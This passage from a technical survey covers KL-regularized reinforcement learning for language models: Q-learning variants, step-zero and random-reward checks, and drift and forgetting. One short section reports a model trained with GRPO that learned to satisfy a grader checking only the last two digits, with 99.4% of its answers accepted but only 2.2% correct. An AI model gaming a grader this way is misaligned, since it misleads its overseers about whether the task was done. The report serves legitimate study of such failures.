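The repair matters more in the multi-step form. Without it, the zero-reward error at each position is the full $-\beta v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)$ instead of a difference between neighboring positions. If the log-partition is 3 at every position of a 100-token response and $\beta$ is 0.1, the one-step loss starts at 0.09, because only the last token has an error. The multi-step loss starts at 9, because all 100 tokens have that error.

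ShiQ also moves a displaced policy back toward the reference model. In the running example, the displaced probabilities are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the log-partition stays at 3, and the responses come from the reference model. The expected logit changes are then −0.0018, +0.0011 and +0.0012, about a fifth to a quarter the size of those from the KL penalty at the same beta and step size.

However, the fixed point is a particular set of logits, not just a set of probabilities. A policy with the reference model's probabilities but a log-partition 3 higher would start with a loss of 0.09 and drift as in the table above.

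### Constant rewards

ShiQ fails the test with a constant reward. If every response receives a reward of $c$, the error at the reference model is $c$ at every position, and all the logits must rise until the log-partition increases by $c/\beta$.

With $c=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, each logit in the running example must rise by 10. When responses are sampled from the reference model, the first expected changes are +0.10, +0.06 and +0.04, so A becomes more likely. After 100 steps, A's probability is about 0.90, and it returns to 0.5 only as the other logits rise by the same amount. A coin-toss reward of 0 or 1 initially has half this effect on average.

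ShiQ's first update changes the policy on responses from the reference model, while DRO's does not, because ShiQ adjusts the policy and its value through the same logits. In the one-token example, however, ShiQ's first update leaves the policy unchanged if the three responses are equally common.

Subtracting the average reward for each prompt removes the problem, but requires several scored responses per prompt or a separate estimate of the average. ShiQ would then lose some of its advantage over methods that compare responses.

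### Experiments with ShiQ

Clavier and colleagues began with a choice among three actions with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1, a uniform reference policy and a beta of 0.5. The optimal probabilities are about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The data came from two other distributions, in which the worst action had a probability of at least 70%. ShiQ and CoPG both reached the optimum. ShiQ also reached it without the repair, but slightly more slowly. As the theory predicts, the wrong starting constant slowed training but did not change the final policy.

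A second experiment used a five-by-five grid with a reward of 4 partway and 3 at the goal. Only ShiQ consistently collected both. DPO and CoPG reached the goal but did not learn to use the intermediate reward. The experiment tests ShiQ's ability to use rewards at individual steps more than it tests the repair.

The language-model experiments used Cohere's R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Each method trained the model for one pass over Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and with the best of four beta values. A reward model scored responses to 128 validation prompts. ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences, and both did better than DPO and a variant of DRO without a value network. ShiQ needs only one response per prompt instead of the two that CoPG needs.

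On UltraFeedback, ShiQ again matched CoPG. DPO reached similar rewards but with a much higher KL divergence. The tuning was uneven, since ShiQ's initial search covered eleven values of beta, while the search for CoPG and DPO covered five.

ShiQ did better than both on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns of a conversation. ShiQ used the reward from each turn, while the other two used the total. The experiment was small, with 160 training and 40 test examples.

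### What the repair changes in practice

Clavier and colleagues also trained versions of ShiQ with one component removed. They report the results only as curves, so the sizes of the differences are hard to state precisely.

| Version | Dialogue data | BFCL-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reference log-partition | Worse than ShiQ | Worse than ShiQ |
| One-step loss | Failed to pass the reward back well | Not tested |
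| Only the first position of each response or turn | Similar to ShiQ | Similar to ShiQ |

The version without the repair also had a higher validation loss early in training, but this is weak evidence because the two versions use different loss functions and the formula already implies that its loss starts higher. The lower reward at a given KL divergence is better evidence, since both trained models are measured on the same scale.

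These runs show that the repair helps when the reward is informative, but none used zero reward, so they do not measure how far an unrepaired model would drift without any signal. The running example suggests that the drift depends on the size of the log-partition, the source of the data and the length of the run.

The first-position version performed similarly to full ShiQ, which also limits what the experiments can show about token-level training. In BFCL-V3, that version had one squared term per turn, so it could use the same rewards as full ShiQ. Its success suggests that where the rewards were placed mattered more than having a loss term for every token.

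### An entropy bonus instead of a reference model

Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, used the logits as Q-values before ShiQ. Their objective has an entropy bonus and no reference model. The one-step loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(r+\bar v(s')-\bar v(s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar v$ is the log-partition of a slowly updated copy of the model. They combine this loss with a multi-step version, which did better than the one-step loss alone on a task of writing sentences that follow from a given premise.

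In the running example, with zero reward and responses sampled from the reference model, the first expected update equals that of an entropy bonus with weight 1, so the policy moves toward the uniform distribution. Normalizing the starting logits would not prevent this, because the offset of 3 affects every response equally and already averages out on these samples.

The premise task also rewarded text with high probability under GPT-2. If that reward were GPT-2's full log-probability, weighted the same as the entropy bonus, the two together would form a KL penalty toward GPT-2. A developer can therefore put a reference model into the reward even when the loss lacks one.

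Guo and colleagues showed that their method can train text generators from scratch. In preliminary experiments, they found that fine-tuning a pretrained model this way was harder, and suggested that this was because the logits take on a new meaning. The missing reference model could also be the cause, and their experiments do not separate the two.

### Learning the value separately

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *B-Coder*, noticed the same problem with pretrained logits while training a model to write programs. They keep the logits for comparing tokens and add a separate network for the value of the text:

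$$Q(s,a)=\alpha\big(\ell(s,a)-\max_{a'}\ell(s,a')\big)+V(s).$$

The softmax of $Q/\alpha$ equals the pretrained policy for any $V$. But if $V$ is wrong, its error can dominate the Bellman loss, and correcting that error can destroy the token preferences in the logits. $V$ is therefore trained with the logits frozen before the model is fine-tuned.

Their Bellman equation also assumes that the frozen pretrained model chooses the most likely token at each later step. This conservative rule evaluates a policy close to the starting model, so it needs less varied data than a search for the best policy. In their training curves, the version with neither the initialization nor the conservative rule kept getting worse, even on its training problems. Both changes made training more stable.

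B-Coder still fails the zero-reward test. With no reward, the only solution to its Bellman equation is $Q=0$ for every token, which makes every token equally likely. In the one-token example with $\alpha=1$, the best value for $V$ gives Q-values of 0.34, −0.17 and −0.58 for A, B and C, and fine-tuning would then push all three toward zero. The full loss also trains on correct human programs, which opposes this push, so the anchor is that data rather than the starting model.

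B-Coder solved 2.30% of the APPS programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 2.20% for CodeRL, which supplied its starting checkpoint. B-Coder used its learned values to choose among 256 generated programs, so the small gain may come from selection rather than better generation.

### Leaving the logits alone

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), from Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, avoids the problem by not using the logits as values. A second model has newly initialized output layers for $Q$ and $V$. When generating text, the program combines them with a model that has only had supervised fine-tuning on the dataset:

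$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\kappa(Q(s,a)-V(s))},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $Q$ and $V$ were exactly zero, the policy would equal the supervised model. The random output layers make this only approximately true at the start. ILQL also includes a small loss term that raises the Q-values of tokens in the dataset, so even with zero reward the final policy leans slightly toward common tokens.

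This approach leaves the supervised model's weights unchanged but requires running two models during generation. It also trains the value layers from scratch, which Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) criticize in *Q-SFT* as a waste of pretraining.

Q-SFT uses token probabilities, rather than logits, as Q-values. Probabilities have no arbitrary constant, so this avoids the offset problem. The loss resembles that of supervised fine-tuning, but it weights each observed token by $w$, computed from the reward and the value of the next text, and splits the remaining $1-w$ equally among all the other tokens.

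If a one-token response earns no reward, $w$ is zero and the loss trains the model toward every token except the observed one. When A, B and C appear at their reference frequencies, their probabilities settle at 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, which reverses their original order. Q-SFT therefore also fails the test if the policy is the trained model alone.

The program that generates text, however, multiplies a supervised model's probabilities by $e^{\kappa p}$, where $p$ is the trained model's probability for the token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and without reward, $p$ is at most about 0.00002, so the combined policy nearly equals the supervised model. Before Q-learning begins, the combined policy differs more from the supervised model. If both models start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\kappa$ is 1, the combined probabilities are 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17.

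Hong and colleagues compared Q-SFT with ILQL using a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. In a game of Twenty Questions, where the player loses one point for each wrong question, Q-SFT scored −13.1, ILQL −14.2 and supervised fine-tuning −17.3. With only 10% of the data, Q-SFT's advantage over ILQL was greater for larger pretrained models. This supports their argument for reusing pretrained outputs, but Q-SFT also replaces ILQL's squared loss with a cross-entropy loss, which could explain part of the gain.

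### A case where no correction was necessary

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained pretrained logits as Q-values without correcting the offset, and found that this worked. Their method learns from example responses instead of rewards. Without discounting, its loss for each token is

$$\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-v(s')\big)^2-\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

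The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the first term links neighboring log-partitions. The paper notes that the initial logits may have a large offset at each position. A KL penalty or a separate value network could stabilize training while the model corrects this offset, but the paper found neither necessary.

This is consistent with the ShiQ ablation. The supervised term keeps pulling the relative logits toward the examples while the other term corrects the offset. Wulfmeier and colleagues also began with a short period of supervised training alone. They wanted to imitate a dataset, so they had no reason to keep the starting model unchanged.

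The loss would still fail the test on the reference model's own responses. In the running example with an offset of 3 and $\lambda=0.1$, the supervised term averages to zero, but the first term changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.23, −0.11 and −0.06. Yet the method worked well on English-to-German translation. Supervised training alone scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 1 scored between 33.7 and 35.7. An uncorrected offset can therefore be harmless when the loss has another strong anchor and the goal is to match new data.

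## Checking a run at step zero and with random rewards

In a real run, the first update depends on the software as well as the loss formula, and a program can score two identical models differently. A loss that keeps the reference model as a fixed point in theory may therefore move the trained model away from it. Many of these software faults show up before the first optimizer step.

### Readings before the first update

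A developer can run these checks on one batch, with the policy loaded as a copy of the reference model. The order matters because an early fault usually makes the later readings unreliable too.

| Step | What to compare | Expected reading | Likely causes of a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tokens that each program receives | Identical | Different chat templates, an added system prompt |
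| 2 | Two passes of the policy over the same batch | Equal log-probabilities | Dropout |
| 3 | Policy and reference model | Every log-ratio 0, KL 0 | Dropout, a quantized reference, the wrong checkpoint or adapter |
| 4 | Training program and sampling program | Probability ratios of 1, up to rounding | Numerical mismatch, truncated sampling |
| 5 | DPO loss and margins | 0.693 and 0 | Reference log-probabilities computed with other settings |
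| 6 | Group advantages when all rewards tie | 0 | A KL or length penalty inside the reward, mixed-up groups |

A DPO loss of 0.693 at step zero is weak evidence by itself that the run starts at the reference model. Suppose scoring errors shift the log-odds between the two responses by $h$, which has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The average loss rises by about $\beta^2\,\mathbb E[h^2]/8$, which is 0.005 at beta 0.1, so the logged loss is 0.698. Yet the odds between the responses in a typical pair are off by a factor of about 7. This error is much easier to see in the margins than in the loss.

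The last check gives every response to a prompt the same reward but varies the reward between prompts. It also catches programs that average over the wrong group.

### Log-ratios that are not zero

Dropout switches off a random part of the network during training. If the policy runs in training mode and the reference model in evaluation mode, their log-ratios are nonzero and change on every pass.

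A quantized reference model stores its weights at lower precision to save memory, so it differs slightly from the original model. Its log-ratios are also nonzero, but they normally repeat from one pass to the next. With zero reward, the KL penalty pulls the policy toward the quantized copy. An average log-ratio of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a 1,000-token response. At beta 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

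A check at step zero can miss a fault in runs that use adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. A program can score the reference model by switching the adapter off, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) do in *Probe with Participation Trophies* with adapters that initially have no effect. If such an adapter is left on by mistake, the log-ratios start at zero as they should, but they stay there because the "reference" now changes with the policy. A KL penalty in the reward then no longer pulls the policy back toward the original model, and DPO's loss stays at 0.693 while its gradient never shrinks. A few updates with a real reward reveal the mistake, since the log-ratios in a correct run should soon move away from zero.

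The opposite mistake occurs when the starting checkpoint includes a trained adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the model as it was before that training, so the log-ratios are wrong from the start.

Chat templates turn a conversation into the text that the model reads. Shao, Li and colleagues note in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that the template for Qwen2.5-Math silently inserts a default system prompt if the conversation has none. Two programs can therefore give the same weights different text. Such differences can change scores a great deal. The untrained 7B model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a subset of MATH, with its default prompt and 68.8% with Latin placeholder text in the prompt.

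### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

At the first update after sampling, the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one should be 1. Mao and colleagues made only one update per group of responses, so the ratio should always have been 1. Yet in 868 of their runs, 1,057 of 434,000 steps had at least one token with a ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. The program had computed the old probabilities in evaluation mode and the new ones in training mode, and evidently the two could differ even with dropout set to zero. An average over the batch could easily hide such rare tokens, so it helps to log the largest and smallest ratios too.

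*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends that when a speedup changes a run's outputs, the first check should be the KL divergence from responses generated in BF16, a 16-bit number format. For models that send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, Verma also recommends checking whether the choice of subnetwork has changed. Verma rates 8-bit weights and activations as safe for generating training responses, but an 8-bit attention cache as unsafe. These judgments come from one practitioner's runs on a few GPUs.

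A mismatch with a small KL divergence can still be harmful. In the earlier example of two mismatched programs, the KL divergence is only 0.0008, yet a constant reward without a baseline pushes logit A by 0.02 at every step. Halving the gap between the programs halves the push but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter, so the KL divergence can look negligible while the push is still large enough to matter.

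Truncated sampling changes the probability ratios in a recognizable way. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$ and discards the rest. At $p=0.8$, the running example never produces C, and A and B appear with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. If the sampler reports those probabilities and the trainer uses the original ones, every ratio of trainer to sampler probability is 0.8.

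### Training on coin tosses

Step-zero checks cover a single update. Training on random rewards tests the whole loop, including clipping, the optimizer and the evaluation.

Suppose a group of four responses receives random rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1 were equally likely and would have given the opposite update. Every possible set of rewards has an equally likely opposite, so without clipping the average gradient is zero, regardless of where the responses came from.

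The noise does not vanish. Mao and colleagues prove that, for responses sampled from the policy, the covariance of the gradient is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F,$$

where $G$ is the group size and $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the weights affect the policy's probabilities. For the same policy, groups of four give about 1.76 times the variance of groups of eight. The prompts and the model determine $F$, so random rewards push different models in different directions.

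A zero-average gradient also does not guarantee zero average change in behavior. Adam rescales each gradient using earlier ones, so its steps need not average zero. Even without Adam, steps that average zero can change the average probability of a response through a second-order effect. For example, a response with log-odds of 2 has a probability of 0.881. Moving the log-odds up or down by 1 with equal chance gives 0.953 or 0.731, which average 0.842. Chen and colleagues calculate the corresponding effect on entropy in a model with two responses. Without clipping, entropy falls on average if the more likely response has a probability below about 0.82, and rises if it is above.

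### How clipping could bias the average

Clipping normally starts removing gradients only at GRPO's second update on the same batch. The table assumes a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

| New probability divided by old | Response with positive advantage | Response with negative advantage | Average under coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the token | No gradient | Raises the token |
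| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises the token | Lowers the token | Cancels |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Lowers the token | Lowers the token |

Outside the clipping range, only gradients that point back toward the old probability remain. Shao and colleagues argue that this favors common tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit, which is impossible, so the bias from clipping can only raise its probability, whereas a token at 0.02 crosses the limit at 0.024. They suggest that over many batches the policy concentrates on what it already tends to do.

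Clipping pulls the model toward the policy that sampled the latest batch. The next batch comes from a newer policy, so clipping does not keep the run near the reference model.

### What random rewards did

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on math questions, using 16 responses per question and no KL penalty. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 points, and assigning rewards by coin toss raised it by 21.4. When every reward was zero, accuracy did not change, as the theory predicts.

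Rewarding responses at random with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also worked, at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one group in 63 contains any reward, so nearly all groups contribute nothing.

Other runs rewarded wrong answers (24.1 points) or putting the answer in a box (13.8 points). Both rewards depend on what the model wrote, so neither tests an uninformative signal.

Other models gained much less with random rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi cite a related experiment by Lv and colleagues, who inverted the rewards on a fraction of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions inverted. At 50%, where the signal averages out, the model did not learn.

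Part of the difference between models arises because the Qwen2.5-Math models often write Python code in their answers. Before training, the 7B model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were right roughly twice as often as the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the model start with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code more often would hurt that model.

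The low starting score also makes the gain look larger. Training with random rewards raised the model's score to about 71%, only two points above its score with the placeholder prompt and no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples. Chen and colleagues cite a stronger objection from Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement in their own random-reward runs and attribute the reported gains to algorithmic heuristics and evaluation artifacts.

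### Four explanations and their tests

| Explanation | Source of the gain | Prediction to test |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping bias | One-sided gradients favor common behavior | No gain without clipping |
| Contamination | Training triggers recall of memorized answers | No gain on new problems |
| Model strength | Accurate models give chance fewer wrong answers to reward | Gains depend on the accuracy of the sampled responses |
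| Reachability | Training draws out skills that the starting model nearly has | Models differ even on identical responses and rewards |

Shao and colleagues removed clipping from the loss in some runs, and in others changed the batch sizes so that each batch gave only one update. The clipped runs improved in accuracy, but neither change produced reliable improvement. However, some runs without clipping reached high scores by chance, and the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still attributes the improvement to clipping bias.

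Chen and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. Their unclipped runs often improved, and some of their clipped runs got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping.

That calculation is less decisive than it seems because it compares absolute sizes. The unclipped part averages zero under coin-toss rewards, so a correction one-seventeenth its size that always pointed the same way would add up to a similar total after about 300 independent samples. An earlier set of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues gives better evidence. No token ever left the clipping range, and some of the random-reward runs still improved. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, though it may make gains more regular in some setups.

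**Contamination.** Mao and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues found evidence that benchmark problems had leaked into Qwen2.5's training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, true rewards produced sustained gains, but random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder math contest, but most of the benefit disappeared on the 2025 contest, held after the models' release.

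Chen and colleagues argue against contamination as the explanation for gains under random rewards, citing a version of Llama that was trained on another model's reasoning and improved under such rewards. But they acknowledge that both its base model and its teacher showed contamination on MATH-500. Their result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more useful because that model may also be contaminated, yet it gained less.

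Unlike Wu and colleagues, Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. An OLMo 2 checkpoint that started at 13.5% gained an average of 26.8 points over eight random-reward runs, and four of the runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain these gains, since the problems were new, but the checkpoint had seen similar problems in training and may already have known the procedure for solving them.

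**Model strength.** Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. Chen and colleagues calculate how much advantage the correct responses lose, on average, when coin tosses replace true rewards:

$$\mathbb E[\text{loss}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 responses, the loss in advantage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The paper concludes that random rewards do less damage to accurate models. But the same expression gives the total advantage that correct responses would have received under true rewards. Random rewards remove all of it on average, leaving zero for both strong and weak models. The formula can help explain why accurate models train more smoothly, but not why their accuracy rises.

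Mao and colleagues define reachability as how far and how readily a model can improve under specified limits on its training. In their most direct test, they trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after the model had begun training on more selective data. They used the same stored responses and the same random rewards for both, with 16 runs per combination.

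| Source of responses | Learner | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Both checkpoints trained on the same data, so the accuracy of the responses cannot explain why the later one gained more. But the later checkpoint also started out more accurate, so the test does not fully separate reachability from strength.

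Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on real questions rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, no evaluation in any run exceeded 23%. Accuracy can therefore rise without training on real problems, but some cue about the task seems necessary.

These runs had some bias because they used top-p sampling at 0.95 and put the log-ratio to the reference model in the loss with a weight of 0.01. This term averages zero only for samples from the full policy. The runs with true rewards left this term out, so the two groups differed in more than the reward.

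Reachability fits the widest range of results, but it describes which models improve better than it describes how they improve. Mao and colleagues leave the mechanism open and suggest some models may learn a better way to produce answers they could already find. Memorized answers could still account for much of the gain on MATH-500.

### Reading a random-reward control

One run provides very little evidence. Across twelve OLMo 2 checkpoints from the later training stage, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and individual runs varied more. If eight runs produce no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 37%, at 95% confidence. If 32 runs produce none, the limit falls to about 11%. The average over all runs is the relevant number, since the best run can be high by chance.

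The benchmark should contain problems written or generated after the model's training data was collected. A large set of new problems is better than a small contest such as the AIME, which has only 30 questions. Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may not be meaningful. The prompt should be the same before and after training, and the untrained model should also be tested with several prompts to make the comparison fair. If training with random rewards still produces a gain, a developer should not attribute that much of a normal run's improvement to the reward.

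Accuracy alone cannot show whether training has changed the model from its reference state. In Mao and colleagues' runs on fully random prompts, accuracy barely changed, but the adapter weights changed slightly more than in the runs that kept the math instruction. A developer should therefore measure the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts.

The shape of the KL curve helps distinguish noise from bias. Near the reference model, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the displacement, so doubling the number of steps doubles the divergence under pure noise and quadruples it under a steady bias. Averaging the log-ratios of fixed responses over several seeds is a second test, because it reduces noise without removing bias shared across seeds.

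Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both set the KL coefficient, beta, to zero, so nothing pulled their policies back toward the reference model. Repeating the random-reward control with the KL penalty planned for the real run also tests whether that penalty limits drift. If it does, the KL divergence should level off, at a lower value for a larger beta.

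## Drift and the loss of earlier abilities

Training with random rewards shows how far a model drifts when there is nothing to learn. Under a real reward, a model that gets better at chemistry questions may get worse at writing code or refusing unsafe requests. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Keeping the reference model as a fixed point does little to prevent it unless training includes a KL penalty throughout, and even then the penalty applies only to the training prompts.

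### The guarantee from starting at the reference

If training follows the exact gradient of the KL-regularized objective $J$ in very small steps, $J$ changes at the rate $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so $J$ cannot fall. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use this argument in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a reward without a KL penalty, and it also holds with one.

At the reference model the penalty is zero, so the objective starts at the reference model's average reward. Every later policy $\pi$ therefore satisfies

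$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r],$$

which rearranges to

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r].$$

Beta times the KL divergence never exceeds the reward gained. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.1, the KL divergence stays under 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the reference model already averages a reward of 0.5, the limit is 5 nats. The fixed point is a special case of this guarantee, because a constant reward allows no gain, which makes the limit zero and keeps the policy at the reference model.

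The ceiling depends on where the run starts. A policy that begins 3 nats away from the reference model has a ceiling 3 nats higher.

Ten nats is a loose limit. A policy that always writes one particular response has a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is that response's probability under the reference model. The guarantee therefore rules out collapse onto any response rarer than about one in 22,000, which includes nearly every specific response of several hundred tokens. But it permits broad changes in behavior. If the reference model answers in the wrong language once in 1,000 responses, a policy that always answers in the wrong language can have a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats. At a beta of 0.001, the limit rises to 1,000 nats, which rules out very little.

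The reward in this formula is also whatever the grader gives, even if the answer is wrong. Moya and colleagues trained a small Qwen2 model to replace digits in a sequence, using a grader that checked only the last two. After training with GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They prove that no correction based only on the policy and the grader's verdicts can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without the risk of also reducing correct ones. A KL penalty uses no other information, so it cannot guarantee this either.

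### Noise and biased gradients

Real training runs estimate the gradient from samples and take finite steps, so the objective can fall. For example, when rewards are assigned by coin toss, the ceiling is zero, but sampling noise still moves the policy.

Suppose the model has two equally likely responses, beta is 0.1, the learning rate is 1, and each step uses eight samples with advantages of +0.5 or −0.5. The noise and the penalty then balance at an average KL divergence of about 0.02. This divergence is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to beta and the batch size. The divergence is small here because a policy with two responses can drift in only one direction, while a language model can drift in a great many.

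A biased estimate of the KL gradient can change or remove the guaranteed limit on drift. With k3 in the loss and gradients taken over whole responses, the limit applies to the forward KL divergence instead of the reverse one. With k1 in the loss there is no limit, because the penalty's expected gradient is zero. GRPO also changes the reward term by dividing by the standard deviation, so the expected update follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Because this function ranges from 0 to $\pi$, even an exact KL gradient would only limit the reverse KL to about 31 nats at beta 0.1.

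### From KL divergence to lost accuracy

Forgetting happens on prompts outside the training set, where the guarantee does not apply. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a bound for an earlier task. For scores between 0 and 1, it amounts to

$$\text{change in average score}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}$ is the KL divergence of whole responses on the earlier task's prompts, averaged over responses from the old policy. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar bound for each update, again measured on the earlier prompts.

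The bound guarantees an accuracy loss of at most 10 percentage points only if $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}$ stays below 0.02 nats. At 2 nats it allows a loss of 100 percentage points, so the 10-nat ceiling would not guarantee any accuracy even if it held on the earlier task.

In practice, models tolerate much more movement than this worst case suggests. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models of several sizes on GSM8K and found that helpfulness dropped once the KL divergence reached about 0.3 nats per token. That is about 300 nats for a 1,000-token response, well above the ideal ceiling at beta 0.1, but only about 9 nats for a 30-token response, just below the ceiling. Larger models lost less helpfulness at the same KL divergence.

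### *RL's Razor*

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. To measure the loss of earlier abilities, they tested the language model on six benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

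In one experiment, dozens of models were trained with different settings to compare the best trade-offs between new and earlier abilities that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could reach. With reinforcement learning, scores on earlier abilities stayed nearly flat as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning could reach the same level on the new skill only by losing earlier abilities, and the loss was steepest in math.

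None of these reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty, either for the robots or for the language models, where the paper's hyperparameter table lists a coefficient of zero. The policy-gradient runs therefore caused little forgetting even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. However, these runs were short, with one pass through the training prompts.

The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, measured on the new task's prompts. To test this with little compute, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to label digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could score perfectly. A quadratic curve in the forward KL divergence explained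 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The reverse KL divergence explained 93%, and the total size of the weight changes explained only 34%. For the language models, the forward KL divergence explained 71%.

To find which part of reinforcement learning keeps the KL divergence small, the paper then compares four methods on the chemistry task. The methods differ in where the responses come from and whether they penalize wrong answers.

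| | Responses from the current policy | Responses from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting |
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO: little forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

Shenfeld and colleagues credit on-policy data because the results depended on the source of the responses, not on the use of wrong answers. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of on-policy data from the effect of starting at a fixed point. The reference model is a fixed point of both methods in the left column when the reward is uninformative, and of neither method in the right column. Training DPO on the same pairs as SimPO would have separated the two explanations, because DPO keeps the reference model as a fixed point on any data.

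For the digit network, Shenfeld and colleagues computed "oracle" labels, which follow the starting model's probabilities restricted to correct answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When the labels came instead from a network already trained by reinforcement learning, the supervised network matched that network. A fixed dataset can therefore preserve earlier abilities if it leads to a policy close to the starting one.

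Their theory suggests why reinforcement learning might find such a policy without help. They prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1, an idealized policy gradient converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting model in KL divergence. The proof assumes that each step fits the model fully to its own correct responses, or at least that the fitting errors have a finite sum over all steps.

Ordinary gradient steps can move the policy farther from the reference model than necessary. If B and C both earn a reward in the running example, the nearest perfect policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Small gradient steps on the logits raise B's probability faster than C's because B is more common. When 99% of responses are correct, the probabilities are about 0.01, 0.82 and 0.17. The KL divergence from the reference model is then 0.76, compared with 0.64 for an equally accurate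 policy that keeps the original odds between B and C.

### *Retaining by Doing*

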